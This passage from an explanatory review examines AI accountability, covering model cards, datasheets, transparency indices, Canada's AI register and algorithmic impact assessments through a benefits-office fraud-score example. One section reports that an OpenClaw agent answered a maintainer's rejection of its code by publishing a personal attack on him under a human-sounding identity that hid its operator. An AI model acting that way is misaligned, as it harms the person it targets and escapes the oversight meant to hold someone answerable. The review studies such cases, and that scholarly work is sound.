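Solozobov also checks four kinds of system for six kinds of record that he thinks every decision needs. Systems that follow fixed, written rules produce five of the six almost automatically, while networks of AI agents can't fully supply any. He says that investigators "repeatedly discover" that compliant organisations can't reconstruct their decisions, but his comparison is an analysis of system designs and doesn't measure how often this happens.

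Records are also only part of accountability. The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) adopts a distinction between technical accountability, in which software produces trustworthy evidence of what it did, and legal accountability, in which institutions use that evidence to hold someone responsible. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a system for technical accountability that would use the recorded conduct of several AI agents to identify what caused a particular harm. A court would still have to decide whether the party that caused the harm was at fault. Even flawless records at the benefits office would not help the applicant if neither she nor the tribunal had a right to see them.

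### The NTIA's chain

The *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published in March 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, proposed dealing with information, oversight and consequences together. The NTIA had received more than 1,400 comments before publishing it. The report treated accountability as a chain in which documentation, disclosure and access to systems support independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences through regulation, legal liability or market pressure. On this view, a gap can open at any link. For example, the benefits office might publish a full description of its software without anyone evaluating it, or it might face no consequences for ignoring a damning evaluation.

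NTIA made eight recommendations. It called on federal agencies to develop guidelines for auditors, improve standard disclosures and require independent evaluation of some high-risk systems. It also recommended creating national registers of high-risk uses, harmful incidents and audits, and making sound AI practices a condition of federal contracts.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected on the day of publication, arguing in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that American businesses should be hiring more developers and engineers, not auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing technology. Voluntary frameworks can work where the customers harmed by a bad product can switch to another. But the developer's customer is the benefits office, and the applicant harmed by a bad score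 can't go elsewhere.

The report was not binding. It relied partly on work that President Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including guidance on testing and evaluation. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, less than ten months after the report appeared, which removed part of the basis for the report's plan for audit guidelines.

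### Gaps that effort may not close

Nguyen and colleagues dispute the assumption behind all these proposals that somebody could close the gap with enough work. They argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", because no one in them can answer, be judged and face consequences. They derived 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Some concern the software, which can't be sued or feel remorse, and others concern the people around it, such as an official who is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene.

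Nguyen and colleagues use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, as their test case. One OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It had a human-sounding identity on several websites, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in public documents about OpenClaw and this incident.

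The incident is a good example of a missing actor, but their general claim is weaker than it sounds. They say that no effort can succeed while the arrangement persists, but they accept that changing it may make accountability possible. For example, if websites required every agent to have a registered operator, the maintainer would have had someone to complain about. Several of the 20 conditions, such as putting profit first or shifting blame through terms of service, also look like the ordinary obstacles that other writers hope to remove.

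### The definitions compared

Whether a reform closes the gap depends on the definition. Suppose the benefits office appointed a senior official with the power to switch off the fraud score, and promised to compensate everyone it wrongly suspended. Nissenbaum's barriers would be much lower, because the office could no longer blame the computer or its supplier. Matthias would have seen a gap only if the score kept learning from new claims, and then the appointment wouldn't help, because the official couldn't predict the score either. For Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, someone would now have a duty to prevent harm, but part of the gap would remain because the caseworker still couldn't explain the flag.

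Raji and colleagues would ask whether anyone had tested the software beforehand. Lechterman would ask whether the office and its claimants agreed on what makes a suspension wrongful. Metcalf and colleagues would ask whether the applicant could enforce the promise, and Jankov and Piernot whether the official could obtain the developer's records. NTIA would consider the promise a consequence with no independent evaluation to support it. Nguyen and colleagues would check that the official could actually switch the software off.

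| The gap | Missing condition | What would count as closing it | Who holds the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict or control the machine well enough to deserve blame | Actor | Someone with enough knowledge and control | Matthias |
| Many hands, bugs, scapegoating and disclaimers hide the people responsible | Actor, consequence | Standards of care, and liability without proof of fault for some harms | Nissenbaum; Cooper and colleagues |
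| Blame, explanation, public answerability or a sense of duty is missing | Actor, account | People who understand the system, know they may have to answer for it, and are able to | Santoni de Sio and Mecacci |
| Developers do not foresee harm, outsiders find it late, and its source is hard to trace | Account | Internal audits before release, with a record of decisions | Raji and colleagues |
| The parties disagree about the terms, or agree and fail to deliver | Any condition in dispute, or the account | Settled terms, and accounts that meet them | Lechterman |
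| No forum can compel the developer, or the public cannot challenge the forum | Forum, consequence | Public access to documents, and a right to contest them and the regulator's judgement | Metcalf and colleagues |
| Whoever has the duty to explain lacks the records | Account | Records from each supplier that allow someone to reconstruct the decision | Jankov and Piernot; Solozobov |
| Information, evaluation and consequences do not connect | Account, forum or consequence | Disclosure that feeds independent evaluation, with penalties for failure | NTIA |
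| Nobody in the arrangement is able to answer | Actor | A different arrangement | Nguyen and colleagues |

Many of these views are compatible, and a single case can involve several gaps at once. But on some practical questions their supporters disagree.

### Whether a company can narrow the gap by auditing itself

Suppose the developer of the fraud score has its own staff audit the score thoroughly before release, and publishes nothing. Raji and colleagues would say that the developer has narrowed the gap. Its auditors can examine data that no outsider would see, and can do so while there is still time to change the product. Raji and colleagues also point out that internal audits have long helped to control risk in finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals.

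Metcalf and colleagues doubt that any audit is enough on its own, because an audit creates no legal obligation to change a harmful product. They note that even after outside audits that made headlines, the results depended on companies choosing to act. A company that audits itself also decides what to look for, and it has a reason not to look too closely, since it can be liable for failing to act on dangers it knew about. Their example is Facebook, whose internal research found that features of Instagram emotionally harmed younger users, which the public learned through a whistleblower.

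Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company, that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation, and that in other industries internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks. The last concession weakens their comparison with those industries, because airlines and drug companies also answer to regulators who can ground an aircraft or withdraw a medicine. Later events at Google also raised doubts about how secure internal critics' jobs are. According to Metcalf and colleagues, Google fired Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of the 2020 paper, after they critically examined its language models. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken company policy.

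Much of the dispute comes from the two definitions of accountability. If it means being answerable for a system, a developer that has studied its product and recorded its decisions is better placed to answer than one that hasn't. But the private audit has not yet created accountability if the term means a relationship with someone who can demand changes.

The second definition fits the applicant's situation better, but the audit could still help her. If the auditors find that the score is unreliable for people with irregular earnings and the developer corrects it, she may never be flagged. If the developer sells the software uncorrected, the audit helps her only if a tribunal or regulator can obtain it, and it may then be her best evidence. A developer who might have to hand over an audit may decide not to commission one, which is one argument for making audits compulsory.

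## Documentation: model cards, datasheets, system cards and registers

A tribunal examining how a developer tested its software needs written records, as does an office deciding whether to buy it. Until 2018, machine learning had no standard form for such records. That year, researchers proposed datasheets for training data and model cards for finished models. Developers have since extended the idea to whole systems, the European Union has written a version of it into law, and governments have begun to publish registers of the algorithms they use.

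### Datasheets

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets. Its questions cover seven stages of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

Suppose the developer of the fraud score trained it on 60,000 old claims, each labelled "honest" or "fraudulent". In the motivation section of the datasheet, the dataset's creators state why they made it and who paid for it, so that a user can judge whose interests shaped it. The composition section covers what each record contains, where the labels came from, what errors the creators know of, and whether the sample represents the wider population. A developer needs this to decide whether the data suit the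 task. If staff had already picked out all 60,000 claimants for investigation, the model might only learn whom staff tend to suspect. The collection section covers how and when the creators obtained the data, and whether the people in it knew and consented, which helps a developer judge whether the data are still current and lawful to use.

The datasheet should record any preprocessing, which is easy to overlook, and whether the original data survive, so that a developer can go back to them. For example, if someone replaced each claimant's monthly earnings with a yearly average, a truthful report of a bad month could later look like an understatement. The uses section lists the tasks the data have already served and any they should not be used for. The distribution section covers licences and other legal restrictions. The maintenance section covers who corrects errors and how users learn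 of corrections, which matters to a developer who plans to rely on the data for years.

Gebru and colleagues also want the questions to influence the people who create the data. They say creators should read every question before collecting data, and the wording discourages yes-or-no answers. In trials at two large technology companies, product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together, so the final version spreads them across the stages. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the form because that would remove the need to think. They say a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

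### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages for each released model. They mainly ask developers to break down test results by group and by combinations of groups. They illustrate the need for combinations with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs. A developer who reports errors by sex and by race only separately can miss the same pattern.

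A card has nine sections. Here is a short one for the fraud score, with invented entries.

| Section | Entry for the fraud score | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, March 2026; a classifier trained on past claims; an address for questions | Whether this is the version in use, and whom to ask about it |
| Intended use | Choosing claims for a caseworker to check; not for suspending payments without other evidence | Whether the office's plan fits the purpose the developer had in mind |
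| Factors | Earnings pattern and age; disability may matter too, but the test data do not include it | Which groups need a separate check |
| Metrics | Honest claims flagged and fraudulent claims missed, with a flag at 0.75 or above | Where to set the cut-off, and which kind of error to tolerate |
| Evaluation data | 10,000 claims from three offices in 2024, all investigated | Whether the results are likely to hold at this office |
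| Training data | 60,000 claims from 2018 to 2023 that staff had chosen to investigate | What biases the model may have learned |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by group (next table) | Whether the errors are acceptable for every group |
| Ethical considerations | A false flag can cost an honest claimant her rent money | What safeguards to put in place |
| Caveats and recommendations | No test on newly self-employed people; repeat the test on local claims before use | What to find out before relying on the score |

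The error rates might look like this:

| Group | Honest claims tested | Of these, flagged | Fraudulent claims tested | Of these, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 9,600 | 459 (4.8%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| Regular earnings | 7,700 | 231 (3%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| Irregular earnings | 1,900 | 228 (12%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Irregular earnings, under 25 | 80 | 16 (20%) | 5 | 2 (40%) |

Before it signs a contract, the office can see from this that the score flags honest people with irregular earnings four times as often as honest people with regular earnings, without catching any more fraud among them. It can also work out that 459 of the 739 claimants flagged in the test, about 62%, were honest. A developer who reported only that the software classified 94% of claims correctly would be telling the truth but hiding this. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several error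 rates together, explaining which ones the developer tried hardest to reduce, and including margins of error where possible. For example, the test included only 80 honest claimants under 25 with irregular earnings, so the true rate of false flags for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 30%.

The most useful entry for the applicant is the intended use, because the office suspended her payments based on a flag alone, which the developer had advised against. She cannot learn from the card why her own claim scored 0.78, whether the figures are true, whether past investigators labelled the test claims correctly, or whether her caseworker ever saw the warning. One of the two example cards that Mitchell and colleagues wrote, for software that scores online comments as toxic, is unusually explicit about individual cases, stating that the model is not intended "to make judgments about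 specific individuals".

Mitchell and colleagues accepted that the quality of a model card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental, and wanted outside audits and other checks as well.

### System cards and the EU technical file

The model, the cut-off, the screen in front of the caseworker and the office's procedures all contributed to the applicant's suspension. A system card can cover more of these than a model card can, although people use the term for two different documents. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, proposed a scorecard for the results of a formal audit, with 56 criteria covering the data, the model, the code and the system around them. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose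 models, often called frontier models, use the term for their own reports on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, report that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is forty pages long and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred. The shared name is unfortunate because auditors use the scorecard to judge a developer, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are describing their own products.

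Even a long model card can leave out the product that people use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents and reports agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of them. Its researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries. Lead author Leon Staufer explains in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that critical behaviours emerge from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model. Similarly, an excellent card for the fraud score would not cover what caseworkers do with it.

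Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a system that the Act classes as high-risk to prepare a technical file before putting the system on the market, and to keep the file up to date. Annex IV lists what the file must contain, including the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and assumptions, the origin of the training data, the arrangements for human oversight, signed and dated test reports, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable risks, later changes, and a plan for monitoring the system in use. Much of this overlaps with a datasheet and a model card, and Annex IV uses the word "datasheets". National authorities have the legal power to demand the file, but the developer does not have to publish it, and people affected by the system cannot demand to see it.

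The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or revoke them. A fraud score that leads to suspensions could therefore qualify. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty was to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

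### How much developers disclose

The largest study of model cards remains the best guide to what developers do when nobody compels them, though it is now mainly of historical interest. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covered 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Fewer than half, 32,111, had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. About 74% of cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. For the 100 most popular models, the figures were 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation. Keywords can show only that a section exists, but the researchers also found that the evaluations tended to give results for a whole test set, with no breakdown by group.

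Automation raised the completion rate for the environmental impact section. Only 639 cards included this section, and in 542 of them its text appeared to come straight from the software that had built the model. Liang and colleagues welcome this automation because it makes developers more aware of their emissions. It also fits Gebru and colleagues' worry that a form can be completed without anyone reflecting on it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) goes further and explores having a language model write the card.

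Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding model cards affects downloads. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes on each. They then compared these models' downloads with those of 92 similar models over the three weeks before and after the cards were added. Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately. This suggests that some people read cards when choosing a model, or at least prefer models that have them, but it does not show that anyone used a model more carefully as a result.

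*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual index, is the best-known measure of how much large AI companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their main models, how the models perform, and how people use them. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. They published many safety and capability tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, and a high score is weak evidence of ability if the model was trained on the questions.

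The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the index had also changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators. The index also added new companies, and its researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies that submitted no report. Still, some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its computing power, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

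*What Carries Forward?* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it scores successive releases on one 24-point scale, though it covers only what developers disclose about a model's initial training. In 24 comparisons between a release and its predecessor, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times, so disclosure has evidently not improved steadily with experience. DeepSeek's score, for example, fell from 6 to 5, then 4, then 3.

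Any such score depends heavily on the checklist. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) puts xAI among the best performers, at 80%, in the same month that Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. The *Atlas* rates the documents for individual models and gives safety evaluations and critical risks nearly half the weight, while Wan and colleagues' index also covers topics such as data sources and usage. The documents are also hard to compare because developers use different headings. The *Atlas* found 947 different section names in the cards for 100 Hugging Face models and the documents for five frontier models, with information on usage under 97 of them.

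Some of the most important facts may not appear in anyone's documents. According to Partnership on AI, a non-profit, the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

### Whether the document describes the system in use

A complete and honest card is of little help if it describes a different version of the software from the one in use. Companies that offer models over the internet can change them at any time by retraining them, rewriting their standing instructions or adjusting their safety filters. Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change a "silent update". To find out whether outsiders could detect a mismatch between card and model, they scored nine developers on 29 questions, using only public documents and ordinary access to the models. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence.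 The average score was 16.4 out of 37.

Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and even Anthropic reported some results from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 lists results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines. Customers can request a version with a date in its name, but the card does not specify which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

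Outsiders could partly make up for this by testing the models themselves, but six of the nine developers had terms of service that restrict such testing or could be read that way. The technical problem of confirming that a model hasn't changed since it was tested seems smaller. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, gives each version an identifier computed from its contents, which testers can check later. This would be harder for a developer whose service combines a model with secret filters and instructions, but Abraham and Bucknall make a good case that most companies could offer far more than they do.

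Knowing the version is also not enough to repeat a test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because they depended on internal tools, private methods, large computing budgets or settings the public cannot use. It also found that such practices are common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google on some points.

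The same mismatch could arise at the benefits office. If the developer replaced version 2.1 of the fraud score with version 2.2, the error rates in the model card might no longer apply to the software that flagged the applicant. Neither the applicant nor the office would know unless the developer announced the change.

### Canada's AI register

A public register lists the AI systems that a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one. Canada's federal government released its own in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 institutions. Each entry gives the system's name, purpose, main users, status, capabilities, data sources and results. It also lists the institution responsible, the developer, and any collections of personal information the system uses.

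Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry. They counted the answers in the fixed fields, such as status and supplier, and coded the written descriptions by hand. For the coding they used an existing framework for public-sector algorithms with three parts:

- **The algorithm:** its data, the kind of support it gives to decisions, and how uncertain its results are.
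- **The bureaucracy:** resources and constraints, administration and training, and laws and policies.
- **Human discretion:** professional expertise, value judgements and rules of thumb.

One researcher did the first round of coding, and the whole team then discussed and revised it. The team also recorded what the entries left out. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so their percentages from the fixed fields are more reliable than their interpretations of the text.

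About 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees. Some 44% were still in development and 39% in use. Departments had built 43% themselves and obtained 38% from outside suppliers, with Microsoft accounting for 46 systems. About 21% use personal information, and another 24% of the entries do not specify their data practices. A journalist or member of parliament could use this information to find a system and question the right department, which would have been hard before.

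The entries contain much less about how people work with the systems. They rarely cover what training staff receive, how staff should check an output, or what they should do when it is wrong. Some entries describe the system as a pilot or an experiment, but many others don't mention that it can make errors, even for tasks such as classification, where some error is certain. For instance, the Canada Border Services Agency has a tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The tool's entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a traveller could not tell from it whether a flag is a hint or triggers a compulsory check.

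Some systems may be missing from the register altogether. Canada's immigration department processes applications for visas and for study and work permits with a widely criticized tool called Chinook, but no entry has that name. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the government had left Chinook out or listed it under another description. In either case, an applicant who searched for it by name would find nothing. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register. Some of the others may not use AI, but readers have no way to check.

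Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as reliable tools for office work, when it should present decisions that people can contest. This is a strong criticism of the entries for systems that score or flag people, but somewhat unfair to the many entries for translation or transcription software, which have little need for an appeals procedure. A tool that only border officers use can still determine which travellers they stop, so the high share of systems for employees is less reassuring than it looks. The study examines only what the government wrote about the systems, so it cannot show whether the border agency's officers actually review flags carefully.

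### Documentation and the five conditions

Of the five conditions, documentation mainly supplies the account. Much of its value comes from the developer writing it before knowing which statements will later embarrass it, as the developer of the fraud score did in March 2026. Because that developer wrote that nobody should suspend payments on a flag alone, the office can't easily claim that the danger was unknown, and the developer can't later pretend that it had recommended suspensions. Someone can also test the stated error rate of 12%.

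Documents can also help identify the actor. An entry in the Canadian register names both the department and the supplier, which makes it harder for either to blame the other. Documents do less to set the standard for judging a system. The developer can disclose that its system wrongly flags 12% of honest people with irregular earnings, but that doesn't settle whether the error rate is acceptable. Developers that choose their own tests will also tend to choose ones they can pass.

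A more serious weakness is that the developer being held to account writes the documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed for their models and the performance in independent use. This need not involve dishonesty. A developer may test a model on tidier data than its customers have, in which case the card will report the test accurately but mislead customers about how the model performs in their own work.

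Documentation alone provides neither a forum nor consequences. The office could buy the fraud score without opening the card, and a caseworker could suspend payments without knowing the card exists. If the applicant found the 12% figure and complained, the developer would have no duty to reply. The EU's technical file is stronger because the law lets an authority demand it and fine a company for giving false information. But the applicant would be no better off if the authority had too few staff to read the files.

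Defenders of documentation mostly accept these limits but argue that documentation makes the other checks possible. Gursoy and Kakadiaris call transparency necessary both for audits and for a meaningful relation between an actor and a forum, though not an end in itself. An auditor who does not know a system's purpose, version or cut-off can hardly judge whether it works as promised.

The reply is largely right but slightly overstated, because some checks need no documents. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recount how Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, then showed with others that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, all without needing a model card. Similarly, an expert for the applicant with access to the software and enough past claims could show that the fraud score often flags honest people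 with irregular earnings. It would be much harder to show that the developer knew this before the office bought the software.

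## Impact assessments

Unlike a model card, which describes software that already exists, an impact assessment forecasts a system's effects. It should therefore begin while the benefits office can still change its plans or drop the purchase. Governments required such forecasts for dams and roads long before they required them for software.

### From environmental reviews to algorithms

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, requires federal agencies to study a major project's likely effects, and the alternatives to it, before going ahead. The public can comment on a draft and sue if the study is inadequate. Metcalf and colleagues credit such lawsuits with establishing a minimum standard of due diligence. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits only uninformed decisions, not unwise ones, so a court that finds the study adequate can't use the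 Act to stop a dam merely because the study predicts serious damage.

Privacy law later adopted the idea. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If it can't reduce the risk, it must consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority can ban the processing. The organisation does not have to publish the assessment.

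In 2018 the AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University, proposed a version for government software. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, wanted public agencies to do five things:

- assess each existing or planned system themselves, including its effects on fairness;
- let outside researchers examine the system over time;
- tell the public about the system, and publish the assessment, before acquiring it;
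- invite public comments and answer them;
- give affected people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

Under this proposal, claimants would have known about the fraud score before the benefits office signed the contract, and someone might have asked about people with irregular earnings. The applicant could also have challenged the assessment after her suspension. Governments have since adopted the self-assessment widely and the other four parts much less often.

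### Canada's questionnaire

Canada launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, and new federal systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before it starts using an automated decision system.

The directive covers more than fully automatic decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any score that an officer sees while deciding, even if the officer has the last word. Its examples include estimating the probability of fraud and matching data from several sources. A department therefore couldn't avoid the assessment by pointing out, as HMRC did, that its staff made the decisions. However, the directive doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue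 Agency, because of its governing statute. The agency pays the Canada Child Benefit, so a Canadian version of HMRC's travel-data exercise could fall outside the directive.

As of May 2026, the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (steps to reduce the risk), worth up to 77. The risk points make up the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 62 points or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. A system that scores 25% or less is at Level I, where the department expects hardly any effect on people. Level II, for moderate effects, extends to 50%, and Level III, for high ones, to 75%. Anything above that is at Level IV.

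Here is how the benefits office might score. The maximums are real and the office's points are invented.

| Risk area | Examples of what counts | Maximum | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerability of clients | 22 | 14 |
| System | What it does, who developed it | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it goes on learning | 15 | 8 |
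| Decision | The type of decision | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; how long they last | 52 | 33 |
| Data | Personal information, number of sources, security | 55 | 32 |
| Total | | 169 | 97 |

The raw score is 97, or about 57% of the maximum. If the office has 50 points for mitigation, it gets no deduction and the fraud-scoring system is at Level III. If it has 62, the score falls to about 82, or 49%, and the system drops to Level II. The office could also reach Level II without any new safeguards by rating the effects of a suspension on people as less severe and giving itself 13 fewer points for impact.

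The level determines the department's duties. The table shows the main ones in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior officials.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by qualified experts, with published findings | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
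| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a public description of the system | As Level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one with any refusal of a benefit | As Level II | As Level II |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
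| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A department can replace the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At every level, the department must test for bias, check its data, take legal advice, monitor results and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

The individual explanation, required from Level II up, is the most useful of these duties for the applicant. If the directive's wording covers a suspension, the office would have to tell her that a score played a part, what data the score was based on and which factors led to the decision. Her letter included none of this. Moving to Level III would help her less than expected, because a caseworker already makes the final decision at her office.

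One instruction in the tool works against the tool's purpose. Officials who don't know the answer to a question are to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has. But an office that has never checked whether its software creates barriers for disabled people would get a lower risk score than one that checked and found that it does. The Secretariat does require a second assessment just before launch, when officials should know more, and the department publishes that one.

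### What departments write

Two published assessments from Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, show how much an assessment depends on the answers given. New information about a past job can oblige officials to recalculate a claim. About 300,000 such cases arise each year, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. To clear the backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officials could then close the "no change" cases without recalculating them.

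The first of Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave the model 27 points, which put it at Level II. The department's later assessment gave a similar model 30 points but put it at Level I. The higher score produced a lower level because the government had revised the questionnaire between the two assessments and the maximum score was now 126, according to an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. At Level I, the department no longer needed an expert review or a notice to claimants.

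The same official completed both forms. When asked whether the programme was under intense public scrutiny, the official answered yes on the first form, which added three points, and no on the second. Public attention may have faded. But if a yes was still worth three points, it would have brought the total to 33, or 26%, and put the model at Level II.

The later form also contains little reasoning about claimants. It repeats one paragraph, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, as the answer to six questions. Three of these questions are about why the effects on people would be brief and reversible, why their rights would be little affected, and why their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy would also be little affected. The form uses one sentence about reducing the inventory of claims to explain both the effect on people's health and the effect on the ecosystem.

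The first form was more informative. It estimated that a claimant whose case the model wrongly closed would lose $300 at the median, or $900 on average. The later form describes the same worst case without the amounts. Both forms state that the model identifies unchanged claims with 90% accuracy, and the first adds that only about 10% of recalculations change anything. Neither makes clear what the 90% measures. It could mean that 90% of the claims marked "no change" really have none, which is no better than closing claims at random, or that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, in which case it could be quite good. The department planned random manual checks, and officers would recalculate any claim that a claimant asked about.

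Neither form records any consultation outside government, and according to both, the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations. Two forms by one official are too few to show how Canada's departments generally behave. But they are public, so anyone can see how thin the answers are, which is an advantage over an unpublished assessment.

A published assessment may still leave parts of a system secret. IRCC (2023), the federal immigration department, published an assessment of a system that uses rules to process applications, but stated in it that the rules may remain secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system. The system's mitigation score was 35, too low for a deduction from its impact score. Public Services and Procurement Canada's AI assistant scored 37, just enough for a deduction that lowered its impact score from 54 to 46. The assistant would have been at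 Level II with or without the deduction.

Few departments complied at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024 there were 22, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The federal register listed 409 systems the following year, but many play no part in decisions about clients or were still in development, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat evidently thought compliance could improve, since its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments sign a report on their compliance. None of these figures measures how often an assessment has led a department to change or abandon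 a system, which would be the most useful thing to know.

### Impacts and harms

The $300 figure illustrates a problem that Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, identified from the history of assessments in other fields. They distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors construct to have something to evaluate. If noise from a new road keeps someone awake, the lost sleep is a harm, and the increase in decibels recorded in the assessment is an impact. Someone has to decide that noise counts, that it should be measured in decibels, and how much is too much. These decisions depend on who takes part in the assessment and who has the power to demand changes.

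Some such translation is unavoidable, because nobody can compare two routes for a road without a common measure. Metcalf and colleagues warn that organisations assessing AI may choose measures that suit their own procedures but are far removed from what people suffer. The Employment Insurance form classes a median loss of $300 as "little to no impact" on economic interests. That may be fair for most people, especially years after the claim, but less clearly so for someone who was $300 short when the rent was due. Similarly, the benefits office could record the applicant's suspension as a reversible delay in payment, since it would eventually pay her the arrears, even if the delay had led to an eviction that it could not reverse.

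Metcalf and colleagues recommend choosing measures that are as close as possible to the actual harm, with help from the people affected. For the fraud score, the office might count honest claimants who fell behind on rent during a suspension. It would have to talk to claimants to discover this harm and follow up with them to measure it.

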